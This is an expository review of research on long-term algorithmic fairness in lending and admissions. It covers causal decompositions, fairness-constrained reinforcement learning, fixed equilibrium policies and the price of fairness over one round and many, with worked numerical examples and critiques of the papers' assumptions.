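Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, measure long-term fairness by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of status at a late step, instead of by the last decision. Group membership affects late status along some paths that pass through the bank's decisions and others that bypass them. A new policy changes only the paths through the decisions, so to make the groups equal, its effect has to cancel the effect of the other paths.

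A policy that can't use group membership directly is less able to do this, because it can favour group B only through features that are more common in B. Hu, Wu and Zhang conclude that changing the policy alone may not achieve long-term fairness. They base this on the structure of the graph and leave a theoretical analysis to later work.

An invented example with two states shows how the obstacle arises. In group A, 60% of people are qualified, and in group B, 20% are. Their chances of being qualified next year are the same in both groups:

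| | If refused | If approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | 70% | 90% |
| Unqualified now | 10% | 40% |

A group-blind policy has one approval rate for qualified people and one for unqualified people, so

next gap = current gap × (share of the qualified who stay qualified − share of the unqualified who become qualified)

The group-blind policy that narrows the gap most in one year is to lend to everyone who is unqualified and refuse everyone who is qualified. The bracket is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the gap falls from 40 points to 12. If the bank may use group membership, it can approve everyone in B, a third of the qualified people in A and nobody else. Both groups are then 50% qualified after a year, but the bank has refused most of A's qualified applicants while approving every unqualified applicant in B.

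Over many years, a group-blind policy would close the gap between the groups in this example, because both face the same chances. But if unqualified people in B were 10 points less likely to become qualified, with or without a loan, any fixed group-blind policy would leave B at least 5 points behind in the long run. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call it "dynamics fairness" when group membership has no direct effect on a person's next state or reward. They argue that where this condition fails, equal long-run well-being requires compensatory treatment of the disadvantaged group. In a simulated resource allocation problem that violated the condition, their algorithm considerably reduced the gap in well-being but earned a slightly lower reward than the same type of algorithm that didn't account for fairness.

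In *Tier Balancing*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) model a socio-economic status that the bank can't observe. It rises after an approval, falls after a refusal, and also depends on whether the person would repay. They prove that one round of decisions can't in general make the groups equal. Under their assumptions, even a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who would repay, widens the gap.

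Tang and colleagues also simulated a counterfactually fair policy, which would make the same decision about a person if she belonged to the other group. When the simulation started from real credit scores, the gap narrowed for about 12 steps and then widened again. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this requirement to reinforcement learning and bounds both the reward lost and the unfairness that remains.

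Since the goals may conflict, Hu, Wu and Zhang again balance them with a weighted sum. Their method, DeepLF, fits a generative model to past data and trains the policy on the futures it simulates. They tested it on two ten-step datasets of 10,000 people each, one synthetic and one based on the Taiwanese data. Their charts show that DeepLF matched or beat Hu and Zhang's method on both kinds of fairness, even though they gave the older method the true rules for how status changes. The policies without a term for long-term fairness were more accurate.

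### Splitting the gain into three parts

Lear and Zhang call their requirement of equal expected gains in qualification "qualification gain parity". They split the gain using two imaginary policies. The first rejects everyone. The second is a hybrid, under which people move between states as they would under the real policy, but each round's gain is the one they would expect after a refusal. The three parts are:

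direct part = gain under the real policy − gain under the hybrid

delayed part = gain under the hybrid − gain under the always-reject policy

environmental part = gain under the always-reject policy

In the two-state example, suppose the bank approves everyone who is qualified and nobody else for two years. Becoming qualified counts as +1 and losing qualification as −1. The average gains, in percentage points, are:

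| | Group A | Group B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct part | +23.6 | +9.2 | +14.4 |
| Delayed part | −4.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Environmental part | −22.4 | +3.2 | −25.6 |
| Total gain | −3.6 | +10.8 | −14.4 |

In group A, 60% of people are qualified in the first year and 58% in the second. A loan makes each of them 20 points more likely to be qualified the next year, so A's direct part is 0.60 × 20 + 0.58 × 20 = 23.6. If the bank refused everyone, the qualified share of A would fall from 60% to 37.6%, so the environmental part is −22.4. Under the hybrid, A's total is −27.2, and subtracting the environmental part leaves a delayed part of −4.8. The delayed part is negative because the first year's loans kept more people qualified, and qualified people can lose that status if the bank then refuses them.

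The delayed part covers only how the policy changes what would happen to people after a refusal. If a loan helps someone become qualified and she gets another loan because of it, the gain from the second loan counts as direct, even though it comes later.

B gains 14.4 points more than A here, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 25.6. Gain parity would have kept the gap at 40, so Lear and Zhang propose a second version of their measure, which adds the groups' initial difference to the difference in gains. In the example, the total is 40 − 14.4 = 25.6, the gap that remains after two years. Parity under this version means that the groups finish equal.

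### Equal chances for people who would gain equally

The benefit of a loan is the borrower's expected gain if approved minus her expected gain if refused. In the example, this benefit is 20 points for qualified people and 30 for unqualified people. Benefit fairness requires that people who would benefit equally have the same chance of approval, whatever their group.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, introduced this requirement with an invented example about cancer surgery. The benefit of surgery rises with the severity of the illness and is the same for men and women who are equally ill. The hospital can treat half its patients, so it treats the most severely ill. This policy is benefit-fair, and Plecko and Bareinboim prove that treating the people with the highest benefit first also gives the best total outcome within a fixed budget. But 75% of men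 get surgery, compared with 25% of women, because the men are more severely ill on average.

The women in the example are less ill because regular screening catches their cancer earlier. If the clinicians consider this difference unfair, they can recalculate each woman's benefit as if her cancer were as advanced as it would be in a man, which makes the treatment rates equal. Lear and Zhang similarly suggest measuring gains in qualification so that the benefit is independent of group.

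The hospital's goal is its patients' survival, so benefit fairness does not reduce its utility. A bank can face a trade-off, because the people who gain most from a loan may not be the ones who repay. In the two-state example, unqualified applicants benefit more from a loan but are less likely to repay it.

Lear and Zhang prove that a group's direct part is the chance of approval times the benefit, summed over all the states its members pass through. A benefit-fair policy gives both groups the same direct part if people at each level of benefit appear equally often in both groups, but otherwise it may not. The bank in the example approves qualified people at the same rate in both groups, yet the direct part favours A by 14.4 points because a larger share of A is qualified.

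Benefit fairness and an equal direct part can both hold when the groups' states differ, although Lear and Zhang describe them as incompatible in that case. A bank that refuses everyone satisfies both. So does a bank that approves all qualified people and two-thirds of unqualified people, because everyone then has an expected benefit of 20 points (1 × 20 or ⅔ × 30). The second bank would probably lose money on many of its loans to unqualified people, so satisfying both may be expensive.

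### Tests in three lending simulations

Lear and Zhang's first method, PPO-C, subtracts a weighted penalty from PPO's objective, based on the squared difference between the groups' total gains. PPO-Cb adds a penalty for benefit unfairness. It compares pairs of applicants from different groups and penalises differences in their chances of approval, most heavily when they would benefit equally.

Lear and Zhang added a random drift to their three versions of the lending simulator, which can move anyone's score up or down, with or without a loan. In the first two versions, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores but has the same drift as the other group. Repayment chances come from Home Credit data in the first version and Lending Club data in the second. In the third, the groups start equal but the disadvantaged group has worse drift.

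PPO-C was fairly competitive on profit and did better than plain PPO, A-PPO and F-PPO-L on its own fairness measure. The benefit term tended to lower profit, though PPO-Cb still made a respectable profit in the second setting, where A-PPO did poorly. PPO-Cb had a smaller difference in gains than PPO-C in the first setting and about the same in the other two, so the added short-term requirement did not make long-term fairness worse.

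Training reduced the direct part more than the delayed part, and the direct part fell further with PPO-Cb. Giving more weight to the benefit term improved benefit fairness and reduced the direct part even more. Lear and Zhang conclude that training changes a policy's immediate impact more effectively than its delayed impact.

Lear and Zhang's simulator may account for much of this. After a refusal, a person's score changes only through drift, and the chances of drift don't depend on the score. A refusal therefore has nearly the same effect on someone whether her score is high or low. If all levels had equal weight, the delayed part would be almost zero. Lear and Zhang give higher levels more weight, so that a rise from 6 to 7 counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 1 to 2. This weighting is the main reason there is a delayed part at all. The result might not hold where a refusal harms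 some people more than others.

### Missing arrows and hidden causes

All of these methods need the right graph, which researchers can draw from knowledge of the field or learn from data with an algorithm. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three such algorithms to the same US census dataset on income, and the graphs differed substantially in their paths from attributes such as race to salary. A path could appear in one graph and be absent or unresolved in another, and its absence doesn't prove that race has no effect. More data may not show which graph is right, since *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives an example of two graphs that produce the same data but lead to different judgements about fairness.

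Hu and Zhang's experiment does not match the graph behind their formula for the long-term effect. The graph has no arrow from group to later status, but their simulator builds in increases that differ between groups, which amounts to adding that arrow.

The methods also assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables in the graph. Suppose loan officers learn in interviews which unqualified applicants have just found steady jobs, and lend only to them. Half of these applicants become qualified within a year, compared with 10% of those the officers refuse. If the jobs account for the whole difference, the loans have no benefit, but data without the interviews would show a benefit of 40 percentage points. A policy trained for benefit fairness on this data would give equal chances of a loan to people with the same estimated benefit, even though the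 estimates are wrong.

Hidden factors can similarly distort the estimated effect of group membership. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) distinguishes hidden factors by whether group membership shares them with the outcome, with intermediate variables such as income, or with background characteristics. Lear and Zhang assume that group membership and qualification share no hidden cause. The two earlier methods assume that all unmeasured influences in the graph are independent of one another.

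None of the lending experiments really tests these assumptions, because the researchers wrote the rules for how people change. Hu and Zhang even gave their algorithm the true rules. DeepLF has to learn them, but Hu, Wu and Zhang evaluated its policies with the same generative model they used for training, so mistakes in that model might not show up in the results. Even with a correct graph, some path-specific effects can't be calculated from observed data. Hu and Zhang propose calculating upper and lower bounds in such cases.

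It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes avoid this question by changing only how a decision-maker perceives race, for instance by putting a different name on a job application. Such an experiment can measure the direct effect of group membership on a decision, but not the effect that reaches an applicant's finances through years of schooling and work, which the long-term measures also need.

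## Steering a population towards an equal state

A designer who wants two groups to end up equal can require fairness at every step, limit the total unfairness over a period, or require fairness only in the state where the population finally settles. The last two leave more room to treat the groups unequally along the way. The evidence on these designs consists of proofs and simulations. Some simulations start from real data, but all of them use invented rules for how decisions change people.

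In the earlier two-state example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B start out qualified. A bank with no fairness requirement on its decisions could close this gap in one year by approving everyone in B but few people in A.

### Fairness at every step

If the bank must also meet demographic parity in that year, the smallest gap it can reach is 18 points, for example by approving 60% of each group: A's qualified members and three-quarters of B's unqualified members. Under equal opportunity, the bank can reduce the gap to 8 points if it approves every qualified person, but it can close the gap completely only by refusing every qualified person in both groups.

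The requirement can also restrict the bank permanently. Suppose unqualified people in B are 10 percentage points less likely to become qualified, with or without a loan. To keep the groups equally qualified under demographic parity, a fixed policy must then approve all of A's qualified members, all of B's unqualified members and no one else.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies a lender that must meet one of these two requirements at every step. Unlike the lender in Zhang and colleagues' model, it plans ahead, maximising its total reward over an episode of a fixed number of steps. The algorithm estimates the dynamics over many episodes by counting what happened after past decisions, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of decisions it has rarely tried, and solves for the best policy. It allows a small gap between groups at first,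 because its estimates are imprecise, and tightens the limit as data accumulate. Deng and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the average gap both shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes.

Deng and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation based on FICO data, with five score levels and eight steps per episode. At a given level of reward, its policies had smaller gaps than policies trained with a penalty on the squared gap. However, the simulated lender valued a repaid loan from one group nine times as highly as the same loan from the other, which probably makes the conflict between reward and equal treatment unusually sharp. They report reward and the gaps at each step, but not the groups' final scores. They acknowledge that stepwise constraints don't solve the problem Liu and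 colleagues found, because the lender's reward still doesn't include the borrowers' well-being.

### A limit on the total

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, limit unfairness over a whole episode instead. In their model, the state is the make-up of the entire population, and an action is a choice of cut-off for each group. Each step brings a loss and a disparity, both between 0 and 1. The disparity can measure a gap in decisions, such as approval rates, or a gap in qualification rates. Over H steps, the policy must

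maximise the total of (1 − loss), subject to: total of (1 − disparity) ≥ c

If H is 10 and c is 9, the total disparity can reach 1. A policy could then have a disparity of 0.5 in each of the first two steps and none afterwards, which would violate a limit of 0.1 at every step.

The policy has to learn the dynamics while it is making real decisions, so it can't guarantee that it will stay within the limit from the start. Yin and colleagues therefore measure how far it falls short:

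regret = total reward of the best policy that meets the limit − total reward of the policy used

distortion = max(0, c − total of (1 − disparity) under the policy used)

Regret over several episodes is the sum of the regret in each. Distortion over several episodes adds the shortfalls and subtracts any surpluses before taking the maximum, so an episode with very little disparity can cancel an earlier one with too much, even though the earlier one may have treated different people unfairly. Regret compares each episode with the best that was possible from that episode's starting state, so it also does not count damage that one episode leaves behind for the next.

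### How L-UCBFair learns

Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, repeats the following steps in each episode:

1. It divides the possible pairs of cut-offs into a finite number of regions. This division stays the same throughout.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it fits a linear regression to the data from all earlier episodes. The regression predicts the total future reward and the total future fairness, meaning the sum of (1 − disparity), for each region.
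3. It adds a bonus to both predictions, which is larger for regions where it has less data. This encourages it to try cut-offs whose effects it doesn't yet know.
4. It scores each region as predicted reward + ν × predicted fairness, where ν is the current price of unfairness. It picks a region at random, favouring those with high scores, and then picks a pair of cut-offs at random within the region.
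5. After the episode, it raises ν if predicted fairness was below c and lowers it if fairness was above c, keeping ν between zero and a cap.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

regret after K episodes ≤ (b × ζ × H² × √(d³) + (V + 1) × H) × √K

Here d is the number of features in the regression, V is the cap on ν, b is an unspecified constant, and ζ grows very slowly with K. The bound on distortion also grows with √K. Average regret and distortion per episode therefore fall towards zero, and halving the bounds on these averages takes about four times as many episodes.

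The constants are very large, though. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, H was 100 and the regression had 64 features, so H² × √(d³) is about 5 million. Even if b and ζ were both 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible regret until the algorithm had run for about 2.6 billion episodes. They trained it for 2,000 steps. The proof supports the design in principle, but it is little help in predicting how the algorithm would perform over any realistic period.

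The proof also assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward, the disparity and the transition probabilities are all linear functions of the same d features of the state and action. Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to find these features, using 100,000 data points from a random policy. The network learned to predict reward and disparity but not transitions, so they had to assume that the transitions were also linear in those features. Each data point is a round of decisions about a whole population, so collecting 100,000 of them outside a simulator would take more than 8,000 years at one round a month.

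### Comparison with short-sighted retraining

Yin and colleagues also tested R-TD3, which applies an existing deep reinforcement learning method and has no guarantees. At step t of an episode, it minimises

(1 − t/H) × loss + (t/H) × disparity

so it puts almost no weight on fairness at the start and all its weight on fairness at the end. They compared both algorithms with "myopic" policies, which retrain at every step to minimise the present loss. One of these, Myopic-Fair, gives equal weight to loss and disparity. Another, Maxmin-Fair, uses the loss of the worse-off group instead of the average.

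In their simulations, people copy whichever choice has worked better for others in their group. If W₁ is the average payoff to qualified people and W₀ the payoff to unqualified people, then:

next qualification rate = q × W₁ / (q × W₁ + (1 − q) × W₀)

Qualification is costly, and an accepted person does better without it, so accepting too many people leads fewer to become qualified.

In the first experiment, which used synthetic data, the reward was the share of the population that was both qualified and accepted. Myopic-Fair had little or no disparity in approval rates, but it drove both groups towards a state where nobody was qualified. With no qualified people to accept, its loss approaches 1. L-UCBFair drove both groups towards full qualification, and its average loss was about 0.5 by the end of training. On the way, it earned up to about 0.1 less reward in a single step than a myopic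 policy with no fairness requirement. In Yin and colleagues' preprint, L-UCBFair's cut-offs at equilibrium averaged 0.49 for one group and 0.38 for the other, although the groups were identical by design.

The second experiment used US census data on income to model how features relate to qualification. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 again had lower average losses than the myopic policies, but they treated the groups less equally in the short term. The largest disparity in approval rates at any single step was 0.005 for Maxmin-Fair, 0.07 for Myopic-Fair, 0.17 for L-UCBFair and 0.81 for R-TD3.

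The myopic policies are weak baselines here because the reward doesn't penalise accepting unqualified people, so a short-sighted lender has no reason to refuse anyone. A real bank would lose money on defaults. Yin and colleagues also tried a reward that gives credit for correct refusals. With that reward, R-TD3 still generally brought the population closer to full qualification than the myopic policies did on synthetic data, but it had no clear advantage on census data, which they report as a negative result.

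Planning ahead also seems to provide much of the benefit. When Yin and colleagues compared R-TD3 with the same method trained for reward alone, the fairness term reduced total disparity but increased total loss.

A limit on total disparity in qualification rates directly constrains the gap between the groups' states. Both R-TD3 and L-UCBFair learned to make the groups equally qualified, but R-TD3 had a lower loss. In one version of this test, R-TD3 reached a better equilibrium that L-UCBFair didn't find.

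### A fixed policy for a target state

*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) argues against policies that keep changing. The effect of a decision may take years to appear, since a loan can last up to 30 years. Each update also means that people with the same features get different decisions before and after it. The paper proposes estimating the dynamics from past data and then choosing one policy that never needs to change.

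They treat each group as a Markov chain. The probability of moving from score x to score k is

Σ over decisions and repayment outcomes (chance of that decision at x × chance of that outcome at x × chance of then moving to k)

The bank controls only the first factor. A distribution of scores is stationary if these movements leave it unchanged. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and the chain doesn't move in a fixed cycle, every starting distribution converges to the same stationary one. The bank can therefore search for a policy whose stationary distribution meets its chosen target.

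In the two-state example, suppose unqualified people in B are 10 points less likely to become qualified. The bank approves every qualified person in both groups, a third of the unqualified people in B and no unqualified people in A. In both groups, 10% of qualified people then lose their qualification each year and 10% of unqualified people gain it, so both groups settle at 50% qualified from any starting point. The gap shrinks by a fifth each year, from 40 points to about 4 after ten years. The policy meets equal opportunity throughout, but not demographic parity. At equilibrium, it approves 50% of A and 67% of B, and the bank bears the cost of lending to unqualified people.

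Rateike and colleagues argue that if their method finds no suitable policy, no other method could keep the population at the target under the same assumptions. This is true if no such policy exists, but their solver could miss one that does. They describe the problem as linear, but the stationary distribution is not a linear function of the approval probabilities. A solver that starts from one guess may therefore stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

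Their main experiments maximize profit while keeping the gap in true positive rates at equilibrium to at most 1 point. They therefore test for equal treatment once the population has settled, and the groups' scores can still differ.

In their first experiment, Rateike and colleagues used FICO data with four score levels, and a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned. At equilibrium, the fixed policy was about as fair as a policy retrained for equal opportunity at every step, which achieved fairness by lending to everyone. The fixed policy's profit was only slightly lower than that of a policy retrained with no fairness requirement. However, it did not treat the groups equally while the population was still settling. The assumed dynamics also favoured the disadvantaged group, whose members had a 60% chance of moving up a level after repaying, compared with 40% for the other group.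 The paper describes a default as leaving the score unchanged, but under the probabilities it lists, 90% of defaulters end up at the lowest level.

The second experiment used the COMPAS data on reoffending, with simulated changes over time. The decision was whether to release a defendant on bail, and the gap is the difference in release rates among people who would not be rearrested. The table shows averages over five runs, with gaps in percentage points.

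| Source of the dynamics | Utility at equilibrium | Gap at equilibrium | Total utility over 200 steps | Average gap over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 0.0489 | 0.9 | 9.81 | 1.7 |
| Past data only | 0.0486 | 7.0 | 9.76 | 6.5 |
| Past data, then updates | 0.0486 | 1.0 | 9.35 | 2.5 |
| Learned from scratch | 0.0425 | 8.0 | 8.35 | 7.7 |

With past data alone, the policy missed its fairness target by 6 points because the estimates of the dynamics were too inaccurate. When the policy was updated during the first ten steps, it almost met the target, but total utility was 4% lower than with past data alone, a loss of about 1% for each point by which the average gap narrowed. A policy learned from scratch achieved 15% less utility than was possible with known dynamics and still missed the target. These figures measure the losses from not knowing the dynamics, but not how much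 utility is lost by requiring fairness, because the comparison includes no policy without a fairness requirement.

### Subsidies and changes to the dynamics

A fixed policy may be fair once the population reaches equilibrium but unfair for years before that. Rateike and colleagues suggest that a government or bank could use subsidies during those years without changing the policy. A one-off subsidy changes people's present scores but not the probabilities of moving between scores, so the population takes a different path to the same equilibrium.

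In the two-state example, suppose a subsidy immediately raises B's qualification rate from 20% to 40%. This cuts the gap from 40 points to 20, which would otherwise take the policy about three years, but both groups still settle at 50%.

Rateike and colleagues tested a subsidy in the FICO simulation by changing the distribution of scores at the third step. The change didn't alter the final state for any of the three starting populations they tried. Two of the populations moved closer to fairness, and one of these met the target from the seventh step onwards. In the third, treatment became less equal and the population took longer to reach equilibrium. A subsidy can therefore make a fixed policy fairer in the short term, but only if it moves scores in the right direction. The simulation left out the cost of the subsidy, so it can't show whether a subsidy would be cheaper than changing the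 lending decisions.

Changing the equilibrium without changing the policy requires changing the dynamics or the chance of repayment. In another test, people refused a loan received advice on how to improve their chances next time. The share of likely repayers who got loans at equilibrium rose from about 81% to about 94%, and the gap between groups stayed within its limit. A government could also regulate the cost of credit so that people with the same score are more likely to repay.

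### When the right intervention depends on the dynamics

*Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) gives an example in which two plausible theories imply opposite policies. A college admits 15% of its applicants each year and wants as many of them as possible to succeed. The disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants and has the same distribution of ability as the other group, but societal bias multiplies its chances of success by a factor s, where 1 means no bias. Under the "representation" theory, s rises when the college admits more of the group, because those admitted become role models. Under the "relative success" theory, s rises when the group's admitted students do well compared with the others, because this weakens a stigma of incompetence.

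Suppose s is 0.9. If the college uses the same cut-off for both groups, it admits 8.6% of the disadvantaged group. It could instead lower that group's cut-off and raise the other so that it admits 15% of each. In their model, the results are:

| | Same cut-off | Equal admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students per 1,000 applicants this year | 135.4 | 134.6 |
| Next year's s, representation | 0.87 | 1.00 |
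| Next year's s, relative success | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Under the representation theory, equal admission rates reduce this year's successes by 0.6% but remove the bias completely. If the college keeps admission rates equal, it has 138.8 successes per 1,000 applicants the next year, compared with 134.8 if it uses the same cut-off for both groups. Under the relative success theory, lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group leaves slightly more bias. A college that plans ahead can then do best by setting a *higher* cut-off for that group. Segal and colleagues note that many people would consider this unfair whatever its long-term effects.

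Under both theories and a mixture of the two, giving more weight to future success made the college's policy fairer, as measured by s. This lowered utility over one step, but over 150 steps utility and fairness rose together. None of the policies had a fairness constraint. The result depends on the college benefiting directly when bias falls, and a lender may not benefit in this way.

They then assumed that the college doesn't know the dynamics and compared three ways of handling this uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws one set of dynamics that fits the data so far and acts as if it were true. A "mean" policy draws several sets and maximises average utility across them, and a "pessimistic" policy maximises utility in the worst of them. Over 500 steps, Thompson sampling did worst on utility and fairness under the relative success and mixed dynamics. Mean policies usually did best.

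Policies often ranked differently on utility than on fairness, so a college could choose a cautious method to protect its results and make its admissions less fair without noticing. Under the representation theory, one pessimistic policy was the fairest and another was the least fair. The two differed only in drawing three or five sets of dynamics, so it isn't clear that pessimism itself helps or harms fairness.

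### Learning on real applicants

To learn unknown dynamics, an algorithm has to make some decisions in order to find out their effects, and outside a simulator, applicants bear the risk. Deng and colleagues' algorithm must approve applicants at every score with a probability of at least k^(−1/3) in episode k, so in its 1,000th episode a bank would still have to give the people least likely to repay at least a 10% chance of approval. As in the first worked example, such loans may leave the borrowers worse off on average. According to Segal and colleagues, Wen and colleagues' method starts with a period of uniformly random decisions, then estimates the dynamics and fixes a policy.

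Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate these methods without deploying them on real populations, which may raise ethical problems. They add that it may be hard to justify temporary unfairness to the people affected when the guarantees depend on assumptions that may be false.

A fixed policy avoids these experiments, but it doesn't adjust if the estimates behind it are wrong. In the two-state example, the bank lends to a third of B's unqualified members because it believes that 30% of those who get loans will become qualified each year. If the true figure is 20%, B settles at 40% qualified instead of 50%, and the groups never become equal. The error would be hard to spot early, because after one year about 23% of B would be qualified, compared with the 26% the bank expected.

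## What fairness costs over one round and over many

In the worked example, demographic parity cost the bank 43% of its profit in a single round. That figure excludes later rounds, when an applicant who loses the bank money this year may become a profitable customer if she repays. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Shahin Jabbari and Chen Wang compare the price of fairness in one round with the price over many. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a policy that looks like the best compromise on old data is still a good one after it has changed the population. Both papers, from 2026, rely on proofs and simulations. Even where the credit scores are real, the effect of a loan on them is assumed.

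### Four kinds of applicant

Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by the lender's expected profit and the expected change in the applicant's score:

| | Score expected to rise | Score expected to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lender expects a profit | Profitable and improving | Extractive candidate |
| Lender expects a loss | Investment candidate | Unprofitable and degrading |

In the worked example, investment candidates are people whose chance of repaying lies between 2/3, where the borrower breaks even, and 0.8, where the bank breaks even. A lender that looks only one round ahead refuses them all.

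Like Liu and colleagues, Jabbari and Wang assume that there are no extractive candidates, meaning candidates a lender could profit from for years while their scores fell.

### A high price for nearly identical groups

Jabbari and Wang prove that, under their limit on the gap in mean scores, the worst-case one-round price of fairness is at least 1 minus a constant times the limit. This price therefore approaches 1, a loss of the lender's whole profit, as the limit approaches zero. They also prove that this can happen even when the groups' score distributions are almost the same, provided the lender never approves anyone in the unprofitable and degrading category.

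In a variant of the worked example, 99% of each group scores 500, and the remaining 1% scores 700 in A and 600 in B. The mean scores are 502 and 501, a gap of 1 point. The only profitable loans are to A's 1%, and they would raise A's mean by 0.525 points. If the gap may not exceed 1 point, the bank has to balance each of these loans with seven loans to people in B at 600, because a loan in A adds 52.5 points and a loan in B only 7.5. The bank would gain 0.5 on the loan in A and lose 3.5 on the seven in B. Its best policy is therefore to refuse everyone, so the limit on the gap costs it 100% of its profit.

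The profit at stake is only 0.0025 per person, though, compared with 0.175 in the original example. The price is also very sensitive to the limit, and would be zero if the limit were 1.525 points instead of 1. As the groups become more alike, the limit has to shrink even faster to keep the price near 1. The theorem shows that the price can be high even when the groups are similar, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss of money in such cases.

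Jabbari and Wang also give conditions that keep the one-round price below 1. Even in the most favourable case, these conditions guarantee only that the price is at most 0.875, and the policy used in the proof refuses everyone in the better-off group.

According to another of their theorems, the best fair policy uses one cut-off for each group, but this can fail if the limit is strict. In the original worked example, no pair of cut-offs brings the gap below 47.25 points. To reach 45, the bank has to refuse A's members at 600 and 700 while lending to some at 500, whose scores it expects to fall.

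Jabbari and Wang also calculated one-round prices for white and Black consumers in the FICO data. The price fell to zero only at a looser limit than in their synthetic data, where the groups' means were 20 points apart on a scale of 100. The FICO scores are real, but they assumed that the chance of repayment rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the score range, so the experiment can't show what fairness would cost a real lender.

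### One borrower over several loans

Suppose an applicant has a repayment chance of 0.7, so the bank expects to lose 0.5 on her first loan. If she repays, she moves up to a band where each loan earns 0.5 on average, and for simplicity she stays there. If she defaults, the bank stops lending to her. Before the first loan, the bank can therefore value each later one at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35:

| Loans so far | Expected total profit |
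|---|---|
| First loan | −0.50 |
| One later loan | −0.15 |
| Two later loans | +0.20 |

The bank expects to recover its loss by the second later loan. A one-round calculation shows only the first row.

The result depends on how heavily the bank discounts later profits. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, two later loans are still enough to recover the loss. With a factor of 0.7, the bank needs three. Below about 0.59, later profits count for so little that the bank never recovers the loss, however long the borrower stays.

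### What the theorems about many rounds require

Jabbari and Wang extend this reasoning to a whole population. People in the two improving categories tend to move up until they reach the highest possible score. The bank loses money on investment candidates at first, but once they reach that score, it earns the maximum profit from them in every round. Because later profits are not discounted, any finite initial loss, however large, becomes a negligible share of the total as the number of rounds grows without limit, and the price of fairness falls towards zero.

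The proof is difficult because an investment candidate who defaults early through bad luck may fall into the worst category, and the bank then stops lending to her. Jabbari and Wang address this in two ways.

In the first version, scores change after every loan. Defaults must be rare among people in the improving categories, and each repaid loan must cut the chance of default by at least two-thirds. The bank lends only to people who have always repaid, so one default permanently ends a person's access to credit. Under these conditions, the utility lost to fairness falls to a level proportional to the chance of default.

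The limit on defaults is much stricter than it sounds:

chance of default ≤ β / (N × highest score)

Here β measures how much more the improving categories contribute to the mean score in A than in B, and N is a large constant. Since β can't exceed the highest score, the chance of default is at most 1/N. The proof as written needs N to be about 2,400, but investment candidates in the worked example default more than 20% of the time. At a default rate of 1 in 2,400, a loan would lose money on average only if a default cost more than 2,000 times what a repaid loan earned. So for an ordinary lender, this theorem covers only people who are profitable from the start, not investment candidates.

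In the second version, the bank makes many loans to each person before her score changes, and the change reflects her average result. Averaging evens out luck, so defaults needn't be rare, and the utility lost to fairness falls to zero. But in the worked example over 100 rounds, the bank would have to make about 5,180 loans to each person between score changes. The theorem also assumes that the expected score change is a positive whole number at every score, which, taken literally, means that nobody is in the worst category.

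Neither policy lends to people in that category, so their scores never change, which can widen the gap between groups. In the worked example, if repeated lending raises everyone who starts at 600 or 700 to 850, the top of the FICO range, it raises 80% of A but only 50% of B. A's mean becomes 780 and B's becomes 675, so the state gap widens from 60 points to 105.

The first theorem states that the gap will be narrower, but its proof leaves out the difference between the shares of A and B that reach the top. The theorem holds if both groups have the same share of people in the worst category, but it can fail if B has a larger share, as a group that has suffered past discrimination may well have.

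A small loss of utility also requires a loose limit, at least as large as the worst category's contribution to either group's mean. If we count scores from 300, the bottom of the FICO range, that contribution is 100 points in B, so the limit would have to be well above the initial 60-point gap between the groups.

### The simulation over 100 steps

Jabbari and Wang tested the idea without these strict conditions by simulating a million people. Scores run from 0 to 100, averaging 90 in group A and 70 in group B, and 70% of the population belongs to A. They ran each of four policies five times. A myopic policy maximises immediate profit. The investment policy lends to everyone whose score it expects to rise. A third policy maximises immediate profit while limiting the gap in expected means to 0.01, and a fourth must make the expected means equal at every step.

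The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than any of the other three. The results appear only as charts, so the profit gained for each point of fairness can't be calculated. A smaller run with 10,000 people and 50 steps produced the same pattern in the gap, with much larger error bars.

The payoffs in the paper's appendix are probably a misprint. A repaid loan earns the lender 2 units and adds 2 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the lender 2 units and lowers the score by 14 points. As printed, these figures would make most of B extractive candidates, which the paper rules out. The two default figures were probably swapped. If so, the lender breaks even at a score of 87.5 and the borrower at 50. About two-thirds of A is then profitable from the start, nearly all of B are investment candidates, and almost nobody is in the worst category, so the population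 is close to ideal for an investment policy.

Even here, on the corrected figures, a typical member of B needs about 16 loans before lending to her becomes profitable. By then the bank has lost about 26 units on her, or 13 times what a repaid loan earns, and it recovers the money only at about the 34th loan. The bank would therefore recover its losses within a horizon of 100 steps but not within one of 30.

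The comparison also shows little about how much profit fairness costs, because its baseline, the myopic policy, ignores later rounds. The investment policy has no fairness requirement. It does best because it is the only one of the four that accounts for later rounds. The two constrained policies also start with an impossible task, because the groups' scores are 20 points apart and no loan can raise a score by more than 2. This may partly explain their lower profits.

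### Judging each policy on the population it creates

Before choosing a policy, a lender and its regulator might plot the available compromises between profit and fairness on past data. Valdrighi and colleagues generate these compromises by minimising

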